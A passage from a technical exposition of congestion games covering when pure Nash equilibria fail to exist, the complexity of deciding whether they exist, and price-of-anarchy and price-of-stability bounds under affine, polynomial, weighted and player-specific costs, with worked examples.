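If both take their direct roads, driver 1 pays 5 and driver 2 pays 20. Driver 2 can go around by C for $4 + 15 = 19$. This raises driver 1's cost to 15, so driver 1 goes around by B for $1 + 10 = 11$. Driver 2 now pays $10 + 12 = 22$ and returns to the direct road for 21. Driver 1 then pays $21 + 3 = 24$ and returns to the direct road for 5. In each of the four profiles a driver gains by switching, so the game has no pure equilibrium. The drivers' costs for a road differ only when a driver is alone on it.

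A pure equilibrium may not exist even when costs are proportional to load, all players have the same origin and destination, and no route has more than two roads. Gairing and colleagues announced a three-player example in 2006, and Tiemann gives the details. Each player has two routes with costs low enough to consider, listed here as a main route and a detour, and $x_j$ is the load on road $e_j$.

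| Player | Main route | Cost of main route | Detour | Cost of detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e2, e5 | $100x_2 + 3x_5$ | e1 | 150 |
| 2 | e4, e5 | $3 + 100x_5$ | e6, e8 | $3x_6 + 150$ |
| 3 | e6, e7 | $100x_6 + 3$ | e2, e3 | $3x_2 + 150$ |

Roads that only one player can use are listed with their cost at load 1. A player's main route costs at most 106 if no one else uses its expensive road and at least 203 otherwise, while a detour always costs between 150 and 156. Each player's best route therefore depends only on whether one particular other player is on that expensive road.

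Player 1's expensive road is e2, which player 3 uses on the detour, so player 1 wants the main route exactly when player 3 takes it. Player 3 likewise wants to match player 2, whose detour uses e6. But player 2 wants the opposite of player 1, because player 1's main route uses e5. At a pure equilibrium, the first two preferences would require players 1 and 2 to make the same choice and the third would require them to make different ones, so no pure equilibrium exists.

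### Weights and player-specific costs together

When each player uses one resource, a game with player-specific costs always has a pure equilibrium if the players have equal weights, but may have none if their weights differ. Milchtaich gives an example without one, in which three players of weights 1, 2 and 3 choose among three resources. He lists payoffs, which can be converted to costs by subtracting each from 1 and multiplying the result by 180.

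All three players can use resource C, which costs each of them $180 - 180/x$ at load $x$. Players 1 and 2 can also use resource B, and player 3 can also use resource A. Each player's cost at any other resource is prohibitive. The players form a ring in which player 1 precedes player 2, player 2 precedes player 3 and player 3 precedes player 1. Where the table gives two costs, the first applies when the remaining player is not on C, and the second applies when that player is on C.

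| Player | Weight | Cost on C if the preceding player is elsewhere | Cost of the alternative | Cost on C if the preceding player is on C | Cost of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 or 120 | 131 or 123 (B) | 135 or 150 | 131 or 123 (B) |
| 2 | 2 | 90 or 144 | 147 (B) | 120 or 150 | 117 (B) |
| 3 | 3 | 120 or 135 | 140 (A) | 144 or 150 | 140 (A) |

Each player prefers C when the preceding player is elsewhere and the alternative when the preceding player is on C. In a pure equilibrium, players would therefore have to alternate around the ring between using C and avoiding it. The ring has three players, an odd number, so two neighbors must make the same choice and no pure equilibrium exists.

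Because of the weights, player 3 reacts to player 2 but not to player 1. If player 1 joins player 3 on C, the load is 4 and player 3 stays at a cost of 135. If player 2 joins instead, the load is 5 and player 3 leaves, because C costs 144 and A costs only 140. With equal weights, the load would be the same in both cases. The example is as small as possible, because weighted singleton games with two players or two resources always have a pure equilibrium.

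### Deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists

Ackermann and Skopalik proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network game with player-specific costs has a pure equilibrium, even if it has only two players. NP consists of the yes-or-no problems for which one can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give one for every problem in NP, and nobody has found such an algorithm. Here a proposed solution is a profile, and checking it takes one shortest-path calculation per driver, because each driver's cost for every road is known once the other driver's route is fixed.

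Ackermann and Skopalik show that the problem is as hard as any in NP by starting from an older NP-complete problem, which is to decide whether two given pairs of places on a map of one-way roads can be connected by routes that share no road. They turn the map into a game with one driver per pair by replacing every road with a small network called a gadget. A driver who crosses a gadget alone has a lowest-cost path through it. Two drivers who cross the same gadget both use its entry road, which has an extremely high cost when shared, and then face a choice of paths with no pure equilibrium.

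At any pure equilibrium of this game, the drivers share no gadget, so their routes on the map share no road. Conversely, suppose two such routes exist, and let each driver take the lowest-cost way through every gadget on their route. A driver may still prefer another route, but only one that avoids the other driver, since sharing costs too much. Such a switch lowers that driver's cost and leaves the other's unchanged, so the drivers soon reach an equilibrium.

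*Network Topology and Equilibrium Existence in Weighted Network Congestion Games* (Milchtaich, 2015) gives another proof, based on a single tie. Two drivers travel from $o$ to $d$ on a network with two junctions, $u$ and $v$.

| Road | Driver 1 alone | Driver 2 alone | Either driver when sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o to u | 10/9 | 40/9 | 10 |
| o to v | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| u to v | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| u to d | 32 | 32 | 32 |
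| v to d | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| o to d | 31 | 62 | 93 |

The only pure equilibrium has driver 1 on $o$–$u$–$v$–$d$, at a cost of $10 + 15 + 5 = 30$, and driver 2 on $o$–$u$–$d$, at a cost of $10 + 32 = 42$. Driver 2 could also take $o$–$v$–$d$ for $27 + 15 = 42$. If sharing the road to $u$ cost even slightly more, driver 2 would move to $o$–$v$–$d$. That would raise driver 1's cost to about 31.1, and driver 1 would take the direct road for 31. Driver 2 would then return to $o$–$u$–$d$, lowering its cost from 37 to about 36.4. Driver 1 would rejoin the road to $u$, and the cycle would repeat.

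Milchtaich inserts the map between $o$ and the road to $u$, so drivers must cross the map to reach that road. Each road on the map has zero cost for a driver who uses it alone and a tiny cost for each driver if both use it. The costs of the connecting roads are set so that both drivers can cross at zero cost only if driver 1 travels between the first pair of places and driver 2 between the second. If two routes with no common road join these pairs, both drivers can cross at zero cost, and the equilibrium survives. Otherwise, driver 2 incurs a positive cost whenever both drivers cross, which breaks the tie and leaves no pure equilibrium. The costs in the table come from a game with common cost functions and drivers of weights 1 and 2, and a version of the proof covers such weighted games.

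Both proofs work only for one-way roads, because a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether two routes with no common road exist when roads are two-way. For that case, Ackermann and Skopalik therefore start from 3-SAT. This is the problem of deciding, given a list of clauses that each contain three variables or their negations, whether some assignment of true and false makes at least one of the three true in every clause.

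In this game, driver 1 passes a fork for each variable and takes the upper or the lower branch. The upper branch contains a road for each clause in which the variable appears without negation, and the lower branch contains one for each clause in which it appears negated. Driver 2 passes the clauses one after another and chooses one of the three roads that belong to each clause. Sharing a road with driver 1 adds a prohibitive cost for driver 2 but no cost for driver 1. Driver 1 therefore sets a variable to true by taking the lower branch, which leaves the roads on the upper branch free for driver 2.

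After the forks, driver 1 crosses the triangle described above from A to C. If every clause has a free road, driver 2 passes them all and reaches their destination, A, directly, so neither driver wants to switch. If some clause has no free road, driver 2's best option is to take a side road to B and cross the triangle from there. Both drivers are then on the triangle, where they have no pure equilibrium. The game therefore has a pure equilibrium exactly when some assignment satisfies every clause.

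The problem becomes tractable for any number of players if the number of roads is fixed, because the number of paths is then fixed too. Ackermann and Skopalik's algorithm tries every way of setting how many players use each path, ignoring which players they are. These numbers determine the load on every road, and therefore which paths each player would be content to use. A standard flow algorithm then tests whether every player can be assigned to such a path while giving each path its set number of players. If so, the assignment is a pure equilibrium. If every choice of numbers fails, the game has none.

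For example, 30 drivers with the same three paths have about 206 trillion profiles but only 496 divisions. But the number of divisions grows quickly with the size of the network. A network with $m$ roads can have up to $2^m$ paths, and the bound on the running time contains $n^{2^m}$. Ackermann and Skopalik left open whether an algorithm can keep the number of roads out of the exponent of $n$. In a conference version, *On the complexity of pure Nash equilibria in player-specific network congestion games* (2007), they conclude that the number of resources affects the difficulty of such problems more than the number of players does.

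Juliane Dunkel and Andreas Schulz proved that the problem is also NP-complete for singleton games with both weights and player-specific costs. Their result needs many players, because when a few players each choose one resource, there are few enough profiles to check one by one.

### Which networks guarantee an equilibrium

In *The Equilibrium Existence Problem in Finite Network Congestion Games* (2006), Milchtaich asked which networks with one origin and one destination guarantee a pure equilibrium by their shape alone. The network specifies only which places the roads connect. A game on it assigns each road a direction, a set of permitted users and a cost function for each player that never falls as load increases. The network guarantees a pure equilibrium if every such game has one.

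Games on parallel links always have a pure equilibrium because they are singleton games. Milchtaich extends this result to some other networks by turning their games into singleton games. Suppose that $n$ drivers can leave an island by ferry or by a bridge, and that several roads lead from the bridge to the ferry's destination. Let $b_i$ and $f_i$ be driver $i$'s cost functions for the bridge and the ferry. If $y$ other drivers take the ferry, driver $i$'s cost on the bridge would be $b_i(n-y)$. This amount does not depend on driver $i$'s own choice, so subtracting it from the cost of every option does not change which option is best for driver $i$.

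After the subtraction, a driver who crosses the bridge pays only for the road beyond it. A driver who takes the ferry, when its load is $x = y + 1$, pays

$$f_i(x) - b_i(n+1-x).$$

As $x$ rises, the first term does not fall and the bridge cost subtracted from it does not rise, so the difference does not fall. The result is a singleton game with player-specific costs that never fall with load, so it must have a pure equilibrium.

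The same method works for the Wheatstone network, which has roads from $o$ to $u$ and $v$, roads from $u$ and $v$ to $d$, and a one-way road from $u$ to $v$. Each player takes exactly one of the two roads out of $o$ and exactly one of the two roads into $d$. One can therefore remove the roads from $o$ to $u$ and from $v$ to $d$ by subtraction, which leaves three parallel links.

The matroid theorem does not cover this network, because its routes contain different numbers of links. Milchtaich proved that a player's routes are the bases of a matroid only if they run through parallel links, or through several sets of parallel links in series. The Wheatstone guarantee does not contradict the counterexamples for non-matroid strategy sets, because the sets in those counterexamples need not be routes in the same network.

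Milchtaich also identified three networks that do not guarantee a pure equilibrium, even if every player's cost on every road is linear:

- the Wheatstone network with an added direct road from $o$ to $d$;
- a triangle with corners $o$, $u$ and $d$ and two roads along each side;
- three stretches in series, each with two parallel roads, and a direct road from $o$ to $d$.

The game based on a tie uses the Wheatstone network with the added road. If the costs of the road from $o$ to $u$ rise from 10/9, 40/9 and 10 to 9/8, 9/2 and 81/8, driver 2 is no longer indifferent and the game has no pure equilibrium. Tiemann's network contains the doubled triangle, because removing e8 turns e6 and e7 into a second route from the origin straight to the destination.

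Any network that contains one of these three also fails to guarantee a pure equilibrium, because the extra roads can be closed to everyone. The known results do not settle every case, such as a triangle with two roads along only two of its sides. In 2015, Milchtaich described the problem for player-specific costs as still open.

In the same paper, Milchtaich solved the problem for players with different weights and common cost functions. In this case, a pure equilibrium is guaranteed only in networks of parallel links, networks made from three parallel links by moving the ends of one link, and networks that join any of these in series. The island network has this guarantee with two roads beyond the bridge but not with three.

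Subtracting the bridge cost has a different effect when players have weights. If the total weight is $W$, a driver of weight $w_i$ who takes a ferry with load $x$ has a remaining cost of $f(x) - b(W - x + w_i)$. This depends on the driver's own weight as well as the load, so the result is not an ordinary weighted singleton game with common costs. Milchtaich proved that games with costs of this more general kind always have a pure equilibrium on three parallel links, but found a game with four players and four links that has none.

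## Price of anarchy when all players share the same costs

The price of anarchy of a game is the social cost of its worst equilibrium divided by the optimal social cost. For a class of games, it is the supremum of this ratio over all games in the class. The *price of stability* uses the best equilibrium instead. The bridge example has only one equilibrium, so both measures are 9/8.

If cost functions can take any form, the price of anarchy has no upper limit. Suppose 100 drivers must cross a bridge. Crossing takes no time with up to 100 cars and 1 minute with 101. One more driver can cross the bridge or take a bypass, which also takes 1 minute. Crossing is an equilibrium choice, but it raises the social cost from 1 to 101. A useful bound therefore requires a limit on how suddenly costs can rise. Most results concern *affine* costs $c_r(x) = a_r x + b_r$ with $a_r, b_r \ge 0$, which at most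 double when a second user joins the first.

### The bound of 5/2

Christodoulou and Koutsoupias (2005), in *The Price of Anarchy of Finite Congestion Games*, and Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein, in *The Price of Routing Unsplittable Flow*, independently proved that the price of anarchy for affine costs and players of equal weight is exactly 5/2. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias derive the upper bound from an inequality that holds for all nonnegative integers $x$ and $y$:

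$$y(x+1) \le \tfrac{5}{3}y^2 + \tfrac{1}{3}x^2.$$

To check the inequality, we multiply by 3 and move everything to one side, which gives $x^2 - 3xy + 5y^2 - 3y \ge 0$. If $y = 0$, the left-hand side is $x^2$. If $y = 1$, it is $(x-1)(x-2)$, which is negative only for $x$ strictly between 1 and 2, where there are no integers. If $y \ge 2$, the quadratic in $x$ has a negative discriminant, so it is always positive.

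Now let $S$ be a pure equilibrium with loads $x_r$, and let $S^*$ be an optimal profile with loads $y_r$. Player $i$ cannot gain by switching to the optimal strategy $S^*_i$ while the others stay put. The switch raises the load on any resource by at most one, so

$$C_i(S) \le C_i(S^*_i, S_{-i}) \le \sum_{r \in S^*_i} c_r(x_r+1).$$

Add these inequalities over all players. Exactly $y_r$ players use resource $r$ in the optimal profile, so its term appears $y_r$ times. Writing $C$ for the social cost, we get

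$$C(S) \le \sum_r y_r\big(a_r(x_r+1) + b_r\big) \le \tfrac{5}{3}C(S^*) + \tfrac{1}{3}C(S).$$

The last step follows from the integer inequality for the terms with $a_r$ and from $b_r y_r \le \tfrac{5}{3} b_r y_r + \tfrac{1}{3} b_r x_r$ for the terms with $b_r$, which holds because $b_r \ge 0$. Subtracting $\tfrac{1}{3}C(S)$ from both sides and multiplying by $\tfrac{3}{2}$ gives $C(S) \le \tfrac{5}{2}C(S^*)$.

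The proof uses the equilibrium condition only once for each player, to rule out a gain from one particular switch. It uses common costs when it groups the terms by resource, because every player who might join $r$ would incur the same cost $c_r(x_r+1)$. With player-specific costs, this cost can differ between players, and the bound also depends on how much the slopes of their cost functions differ.

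### A game that reaches the bound

The integer inequality holds with equality only when $y = 1$ and $x$ is 1 or 2, or when both loads are zero. In a game with a ratio of exactly 5/2, every resource that contributes to the cost must therefore have one user at the optimum and one or two at the equilibrium. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias give such a game with three players and six resources, each with a cost equal to its load. Player $i$ chooses either $\{g_i, h_i\}$ or $\{g_{i+1}, h_{i-1}, h_{i+1}\}$, with indices wrapping around from 3 to 1.

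| Player | Smaller set | Larger set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | g1, h1 | g2, h3, h2 |
| 2 | g2, h2 | g3, h1, h3 |
| 3 | g3, h3 | g1, h2, h1 |

When all three players take the larger set, each $g$ resource has one user and each $h$ resource has two, so each player's cost is $1 + 2 + 2 = 5$. If player 1 switched to the smaller set, g1 would have two users and h1 three, so player 1's cost would still be 5. By symmetry, no player gains by switching, so the profile is an equilibrium, with a social cost of 15. When all three take the smaller set, each resource has one user and each player's cost is 2, for a social cost of 6. The ratio is $15/6 = 5/2$.

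The optimal profile is also an equilibrium, since a player who left it would incur a cost of 6 instead of 2. The game's price of stability is therefore 1. With only two players, the price of anarchy for affine costs is 2.

### Smoothness, mixed equilibria and learning

Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, turned this kind of proof into a general method. A game is *$(\lambda, \mu)$-smooth* if every two profiles $S$ and $S^*$ satisfy

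$$\lambda\, C(S^*) + \mu\, C(S) \;\ge\; \sum_i C_i(S^*_i, S_{-i}),$$

with $\lambda > 0$ and $\mu < 1$. If $S$ is an equilibrium, the sum on the right is at least $C(S)$, so $C(S)$ is at most $\lambda/(1-\mu)$ times $C(S^*)$. Games with affine costs are $(5/3, 1/3)$-smooth, which gives 5/2 again.

Smoothness is a condition on all profiles, not only equilibria, so it applies to every outcome of a random $S$. At a mixed equilibrium, each player's expected cost is at most what it would be if they always played $S^*_i$. Adding these inequalities and applying smoothness to each outcome gives the same bound for the expected social cost. Players do not have to randomize independently, because the argument needs only that no player could lower their expected cost by committing in advance to one fixed strategy. A distribution over profiles with this property is a *coarse correlated equilibrium*.

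Roughgarden illustrates the difference with four players who each choose one of six servers, numbered 0 to 5, with cost equal to load. At a pure equilibrium, the players are all on different servers and each have cost 1. If each player chooses a server at random, they are at a mixed equilibrium with an expected cost of 1.5 each. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a coin toss selects the even or the odd servers, and the four players are placed at random on those three servers, two on one and one on each of the others. Each player's expected cost is again 1.5, and a player who always used the same server instead would have the same expected cost. A player who saw their own assignment could do better by moving to the next server, which is always empty. The social cost is 6, compared with 4 at a pure equilibrium, which is well within the bound.

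Players can reach such outcomes by learning. Suppose they play the same game every day, and define a player's *regret* as their average cost so far minus the average cost they would have had with the best fixed strategy. Standard learning algorithms make regret tend to zero whatever the other players do. If every player's regret tends to zero, the average social cost is at most 5/2 times the optimum, plus an error that tends to zero, even if the players' choices never settle down. This matters because players may be unable to find an equilibrium, and some smooth games, including some weighted congestion games, have no pure equilibrium.

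The guarantee also weakens gradually for approximate equilibria. If no player can lower their cost by more than a factor of $1+\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon < 2$, the same proof gives a bound of $5(1+\varepsilon)/(2-\varepsilon)$ for affine costs. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ this is about 2.9.

Roughgarden proved that, for any set of nonnegative cost functions that never fall with load, the best smoothness bound equals the worst-case price of anarchy of pure equilibria over all congestion games with cost functions from that set. The bound is therefore not too high for pure equilibria, even though the smoothness proof also covers many other outcomes.

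This can fail if the strategies are also restricted. When everyone chooses from the same parallel links and costs are affine, pure equilibria cost at most 4/3 times the optimum. But two drivers who toss coins to choose between identical roads are in a mixed equilibrium with an expected cost of 3/2 times the optimum. Smoothness bounds also apply to mixed equilibria, so no smoothness proof can give 4/3. Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2019) note in *When Smoothness is Not Enough* that these bounds can also fail to be tight when the social cost is not the sum of the players' costs, as when drivers pay tolls that the planner does not count.

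Vanishing regret is also a weak standard of good play. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) constructs linear congestion games and learning algorithms in which regret vanishes quickly even though every player, in every round, uses a strategy that is worse than some alternative whatever the others do. The cost bound still holds for these outcomes, but we can infer little from it about whether sensible players would produce them.

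### Weights and steeper costs

When players have different weights, the price of anarchy for affine costs rises to $(3+\sqrt5)/2 \approx 2.618$. The social cost here counts each player's cost in proportion to their weight, so it is still $\sum_r x_r c_r(x_r)$. Awerbuch and colleagues multiply each player's equilibrium condition by that player's weight and add the results. The squared weights of a resource's users sum to at most the square of their total weight, which gives

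$$C(S) \le \sum_r a_r x_r y_r + C(S^*) \le \sqrt{C(S)\,C(S^*)} + C(S^*).$$

The second step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to get $\rho^2 \le \rho + 1$, where $\rho^2 = C(S)/C(S^*)$. So $\rho$ is at most the golden ratio $\varphi = (1+\sqrt5)/2$, and $\rho^2$ is at most $\varphi^2 \approx 2.618$. The same value holds for mixed equilibria.

Four drivers and three towns are enough to reach a price of anarchy of $\varphi^2$, where $\varphi$ is the golden ratio. The roads from $u$ to $v$, from $u$ to $w$, and in each direction between $v$ and $w$ have costs equal to their loads, and the roads from $v$ and $w$ back to $u$ cost nothing. Two drivers of weight $\varphi$ start from $u$, one bound for $v$ and the other for $w$. Two drivers of weight 1 travel between $v$ and $w$, one in each direction. In the worst equilibrium, every driver travels through the third town. The driver from $u$ to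 $v$ then has cost $(\varphi+1) + \varphi$, and would have the same cost, $2\varphi+1$, on the direct road. The driver from $v$ to $w$ has cost $\varphi+1$ by either route. The social cost is $\varphi^2$ times what it would be if all four drivers took their direct roads. If every driver has weight 1, the same detours form an equilibrium with a social cost of 10, compared with 4 on the direct roads, so this network also reaches the ratio of 5/2 for unweighted players.

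For polynomial costs of degree at most $d$ with nonnegative coefficients, the price of anarchy grows very quickly with $d$. Let $\Phi_d$ be the positive solution of $(x+1)^d = x^{d+1}$, which is roughly $d/\ln d$ for large $d$. *The Price of Stability of Weighted Congestion Games* (Christodoulou, Gairing and colleagues, 2018) reports that the price of anarchy for weighted games is exactly $\Phi_d^{d+1}$. This is 2.618 for $d = 1$, about 9.9 for $d = 2$ and about 47.8 for $d = 3$. With equal weights, the price of anarchy lies between $\lfloor\Phi_d\rfloor^{d+1}$ and $\Phi_d^{d+1}$.

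A simple case shows where the equation comes from. Suppose every resource has the cost function $x^d$, with a load of 1 at the optimum and $x$ at the equilibrium. The players' equilibrium costs then total $x^{d+1}$ per resource. The costs they would each face by switching alone to their optimal strategies total $(x+1)^d$ per resource. The loads can form an equilibrium only if $x^{d+1} \le (x+1)^d$, which means that $x$ is at most $\Phi_d$.

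These values are much higher than in the model with infinitely many negligible drivers, where the price of anarchy is 4/3 for affine costs and of order $d/\ln d$ for polynomial costs. A negligible driver who switches roads does not add to the load on the new road, so the "+1" in the equilibrium condition disappears.

### The cost of the best equilibrium

A planner who can recommend a profile but cannot enforce it might try to steer the players to the best equilibrium. The price of stability is the ratio of that equilibrium's cost to the optimal cost. For affine costs and equal weights, it is at most 2, because a profile that minimizes the potential costs at most twice the optimum. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias (2005), in *On the price of anarchy and stability of correlated equilibria*, lowered the bound to 8/5 by using the fact that this profile is also an equilibrium.

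Let $U(S) = \sum_r (a_r+b_r)x_r$ be the players' total cost if each had their resources to themselves. Since the potential is half of $C + U$, a profile $S$ that minimizes it satisfies

$$C(S) + U(S) \le C(S^*) + U(S^*).$$

The equilibrium condition, summed over the players, gives $C(S) \le \sum_r a_r x_r y_r + U(S^*)$. Adding the two inequalities and applying

$$xy + 2y - x \le \tfrac{1}{8}x^2 + 2y^2,$$

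which holds for nonnegative integers, yields $2C(S) \le \tfrac{1}{8}C(S) + 3C(S^*)$. Hence $C(S) \le \tfrac{8}{5}C(S^*)$.

In the same paper, Christodoulou and Koutsoupias construct games whose price of stability approaches $1 + \sqrt3/3 \approx 1.577$ as the number of players grows. Each player has two strategies, one of which never costs more than the other, whatever the other players do. Adding a tiny cost to the other strategy makes the preference strict and the equilibrium unique. According to Christodoulou and colleagues, later work proved that 1.577 is the exact price of stability for affine costs.

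For polynomial costs of degree at most $d$ and players of equal weight, the price of stability is at most $d+1$. Since $1^d + 2^d + \dots + x^d$ is at least $x^{d+1}/(d+1)$, the potential is at least $1/(d+1)$ of the social cost, and it is at most the social cost. A state that minimizes the potential therefore has social cost at most $d+1$ times the optimum. The best possible bound also grows linearly in $d$, which is much slower than the price of anarchy grows.

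Weights remove most of this advantage. Christodoulou and colleagues construct weighted games whose only equilibrium has about $(\Phi_d/2)^{d+1}$ times the optimal cost. Even in singleton games, the price of stability can be of order $2^d/d$. The weights in these examples form a geometric sequence, so the heaviest player can be far heavier than the lightest. If the weights are closer together, some profile costs at most $(d+3)/2$ times the optimum and is an approximate equilibrium, meaning that no player can reduce their cost by more than a limited factor.

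### Symmetry and network structure

A game is *symmetric* if all players have the same strategies. For a symmetric game with $N$ players and affine costs, Christodoulou and Koutsoupias proved that the price of anarchy is

$$\frac{5N-2}{2N+1},$$

which is 13/7, or about 1.86, for three players and about 2.48 for a hundred. In a symmetric game, a player could switch to any other player's optimal strategy as well as their own. Some of these strategies contain resources that the player already uses, and on those the switch would not raise the load. Averaged over all the strategies, this tightens the bound, but the saving shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. Bhawalkar, Gairing and Roughgarden, in *Weighted Congestion Games*, proved that symmetry also makes no difference in the limit for general cost functions.

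Symmetry lowers the price of anarchy more when the network is also simple. Suppose two drivers choose between a road that costs $x$ at load $x$ and a road that always costs 2. If both take the first road, each has cost 2 and neither gains by switching, so this is a pure equilibrium with social cost 4. The optimum puts them on different roads, with social cost 3. The ratio of 4/3 is the worst possible for pure equilibria on parallel links with affine costs.

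Hao and Michini, in *Inefficiency of pure Nash equilibria in network congestion games*, studied how much more general the network can be before the price of anarchy rises. A *series-parallel* network is one that can be built from single roads by repeatedly joining networks end to end or side by side. In an *extension-parallel* network, each end-to-end join can add only one road. Two pairs of parallel roads joined end to end are therefore series-parallel but not extension-parallel. The table gives the price of anarchy of pure equilibria when players have equal weights and the same origin and destination.

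| Network | Affine costs | Polynomial costs of degree at most d |
|---|---|---|
| Extension-parallel, including parallel links | 4/3 | of order d/ln d |
| Series-parallel | between 27/19 (about 1.42) and 2 | between order 2^d/d and 2^(d+1) − 1 |
| Any network | 5/2 in the limit of many players | at least ⌊Φ_d⌋^(d+1) |

The bound $2^{d+1} - 1$ is the largest possible ratio of the increase in a road's total cost when one more driver joins to the cost each driver there had before. If each of a road's $x$ drivers has a cost of $x^d$, a second driver raises the total cost from 1 to $2^{d+1}$, an increase of $2^{d+1} - 1$.

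Limiting each player to one resource does not lower the price of anarchy if players have access to different resources. Bhawalkar and colleagues cite earlier work showing that these singleton games reach 5/2 for affine costs. When players have weights, even symmetry does not lower it. For polynomial costs, Bhawalkar and colleagues proved that weighted games on parallel links have the same price of anarchy as weighted games in general.

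The effect of symmetry also depends on how social cost is measured. If it is the cost of the worst-off player, the price of anarchy for affine costs is still at most 5/2 in symmetric games, but in other games it grows in proportion to $\sqrt N$. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias give an example in which one traveler crosses several stages in a row, each with its own local drivers. In a version with ten stages, each stage has nine local drivers, one short road that costs $x$ at load $x$, and nine long roads that cost $10x$. If everyone uses the short roads, each stage costs each user 10. This is an equilibrium, because an empty long road would also cost 10, and the traveler's total cost is 100. If the local drivers used separate long roads instead, no player's cost would exceed 10, so the ratio for the worst-off player is 10. For the sum of all costs, the ratio is only 4/3, because the equilibrium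 costs 1,000 and the best division of traffic costs 750.

### How fragile the worst equilibria are

In the three-player game that reaches 5/2, every player is indifferent between the larger and smaller sets. Hill and colleagues proved that in any game that reaches the price of anarchy of its class, every player must likewise be indifferent between their equilibrium strategy and their strategy in the optimal profile. The theorem covers costs built from nonnegative, nondecreasing and convex functions, with or without tolls that depend on each road's own cost function.

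The *stability margin* $s$ measures how strongly players prefer their equilibrium strategies. It is the sum, over all players, of the increase in a player's own cost from switching alone to their strategy in the social optimum, divided by the social cost at the equilibrium. For a smooth game without tolls, an earlier result bounds the ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost by the larger of 1 and $\lambda/(1-\mu+s)$. For affine costs this is $5/(2+3s)$, which falls from 2.5 at $s = 0$ to about 1.9 at $s = 0.2$ and to 1 at $s = 1$. Hill and colleagues use linear programming to compute bounds that are lower for some margins and also apply to games with tolls.

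Piliouras and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by studying how players might learn. In the three-player game, the potential is at its maximum of 12 when everyone takes the larger set. If one player switches to the smaller set, that player's cost and the potential stay the same. Either of the others can then lower their own cost by 2 by switching, and the last player can then lower theirs by 4. The larger set never has a lower cost than the smaller one, and its cost is strictly higher if either of the other players has any chance of using the smaller set. Players who gradually shift toward lower-cost strategies therefore move away from the bad equilibrium, unless they start exactly there or at a profile one cost-neutral switch away.

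The four-driver network behaves slightly differently. With equal weights, its potential is 8 at the bad equilibrium, 4 at the optimum and 9 at its maximum. The bad equilibrium is a saddle point, where the potential falls in some directions and rises in others. Players can approach it and stay nearby for a while, but almost every path eventually leads away.

Exact indifference is easy to remove without lowering the ratio much. Suppose the smaller set costs each player in the three-player game an extra 0.1. At the bad equilibrium, switching would then cost 5.1 while staying costs 5, so every player strictly prefers to stay, and the ratio is still $5/2.1 \approx 2.4$. But the equilibrium remains delicate, because a player gains by switching if each of the others uses the smaller set with probability above 2.5%. Piliouras and colleagues find more generally that, after a small change of this kind,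 learning leads to the bad equilibrium from only a negligible share of starting points.

These results suggest that ratios near 5/2 are unlikely in practice, but some inefficiency can persist. In the games with a price of stability near 1.577, each player has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. A learning process that finds lower-cost strategies would therefore not lead players away from the equilibrium in which they all play their best strategies.

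### Affine costs with a negative intercept

The bound of 5/2 assumes that the constant $b_r$ is not negative. Piliouras and colleagues point out that a cost can be positive and increasing at every possible load and still violate this assumption. For example, a machine might need 1 second for its first task and 2 seconds for each later one because it has to cool down in between, so $x$ tasks take $2x - 1$ seconds. Fitting a straight line to measured delays can also produce a negative intercept.

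They prove that the price of anarchy has no upper limit once such costs are allowed, even with two players who have two strategies each. One such game has four resources in a two-by-two grid. Player 1 chooses a row and player 2 chooses a column, so they always share exactly one resource. Every resource costs 1 for a single user, and the costs for two users are as follows.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
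| Top | 100 | 2 |
| Bottom | 99 | 100 |

Each player's cost is the sum of the costs of the shared resource and one resource that they use alone. If they choose bottom and left, each has cost $99 + 1 = 100$. This is an equilibrium because switching alone would raise either player's cost to 101. If they chose top and right, each would have cost 3. The ratio is 100/3, and replacing 99 and 100 with larger numbers makes it arbitrarily large. All four cost functions are affine and increasing. For example, the top left resource has cost function $99x - 98$.

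That resource also shows where the proof fails. It has one user at the equilibrium and one at the optimum, so the proof would require its cost for two users, 100, to be at most $\tfrac{5}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3} = 2$. A second user can at most double the cost when the intercept is nonnegative, but a negative intercept means the cost can rise a hundredfold, much like the cost of the bridge with 101 cars.

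If players randomize, the price of anarchy can be unbounded even when the cost functions are not steep. In another family of games, two players each have cost $\varepsilon^2$ when they coordinate and $\varepsilon$ when they do not. If both toss coins, each has an expected cost of $(\varepsilon + \varepsilon^2)/2$. The ratio to the optimum grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, even though the slopes of the cost functions become arbitrarily small, because the optimal cost is smaller still.

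Piliouras and colleagues also average the cost over equilibria, weighting each by the share of starting points from which learning leads to it. For games much like the one in the table, this average is at most twice the optimum, so players rarely end up at the high-cost equilibrium. But subtracting the same amount from every player's cost can make even the average ratio arbitrarily large, because the optimal cost moves toward zero while the players' incentives stay the same. Adding a constant lowers the ratio. If 900 were added to each player's cost in the table's game, the costs would be 1,000 and 903, and the ratio would fall from 33 to about 1.1, although nobody would behave differently.

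## Price of anarchy when costs are player-specific

With common affine costs and equal weights, an equilibrium costs at most 5/2 times the optimum. No constant bound exists when costs are player-specific, because players can occupy resources at equilibrium that others need much more.

Suppose an urgent delivery truck and nine tourists can all use road A, which takes $x$ minutes at load $x$. Each minute costs the truck 10 dollars and a tourist 10 cents. The truck can instead use a freight road that always takes 9.9 minutes, and the tourists can use a scenic road that always takes 10. If all nine tourists use A, each has a cost of 0.90 dollars, less than the 1 dollar of the scenic road. The truck takes the freight road for 99 dollars, because joining the tourists would cost it 100. This is an equilibrium with a social cost of $99 + 8.10 = 107.10$ dollars. If the tourists took the scenic road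 and left A to the truck, the social cost would be $10 + 9 = 19$ dollars, so the equilibrium costs about 5.6 times as much.

If the tourists' time were worth almost nothing and the freight road took 10 minutes, the ratio would be close to 10. The ratio similarly comes close to $n$ in a version with $n$ players, so no constant bounds it for games of every size. With affine costs and equal weights, the ratio is at most $n$. A player who switches to their optimal strategy faces a load of at most $n$ on any resource, and an affine cost with a nonnegative constant is at most $n$ times as high at load $n$ as at load 1.

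### The slope ratio

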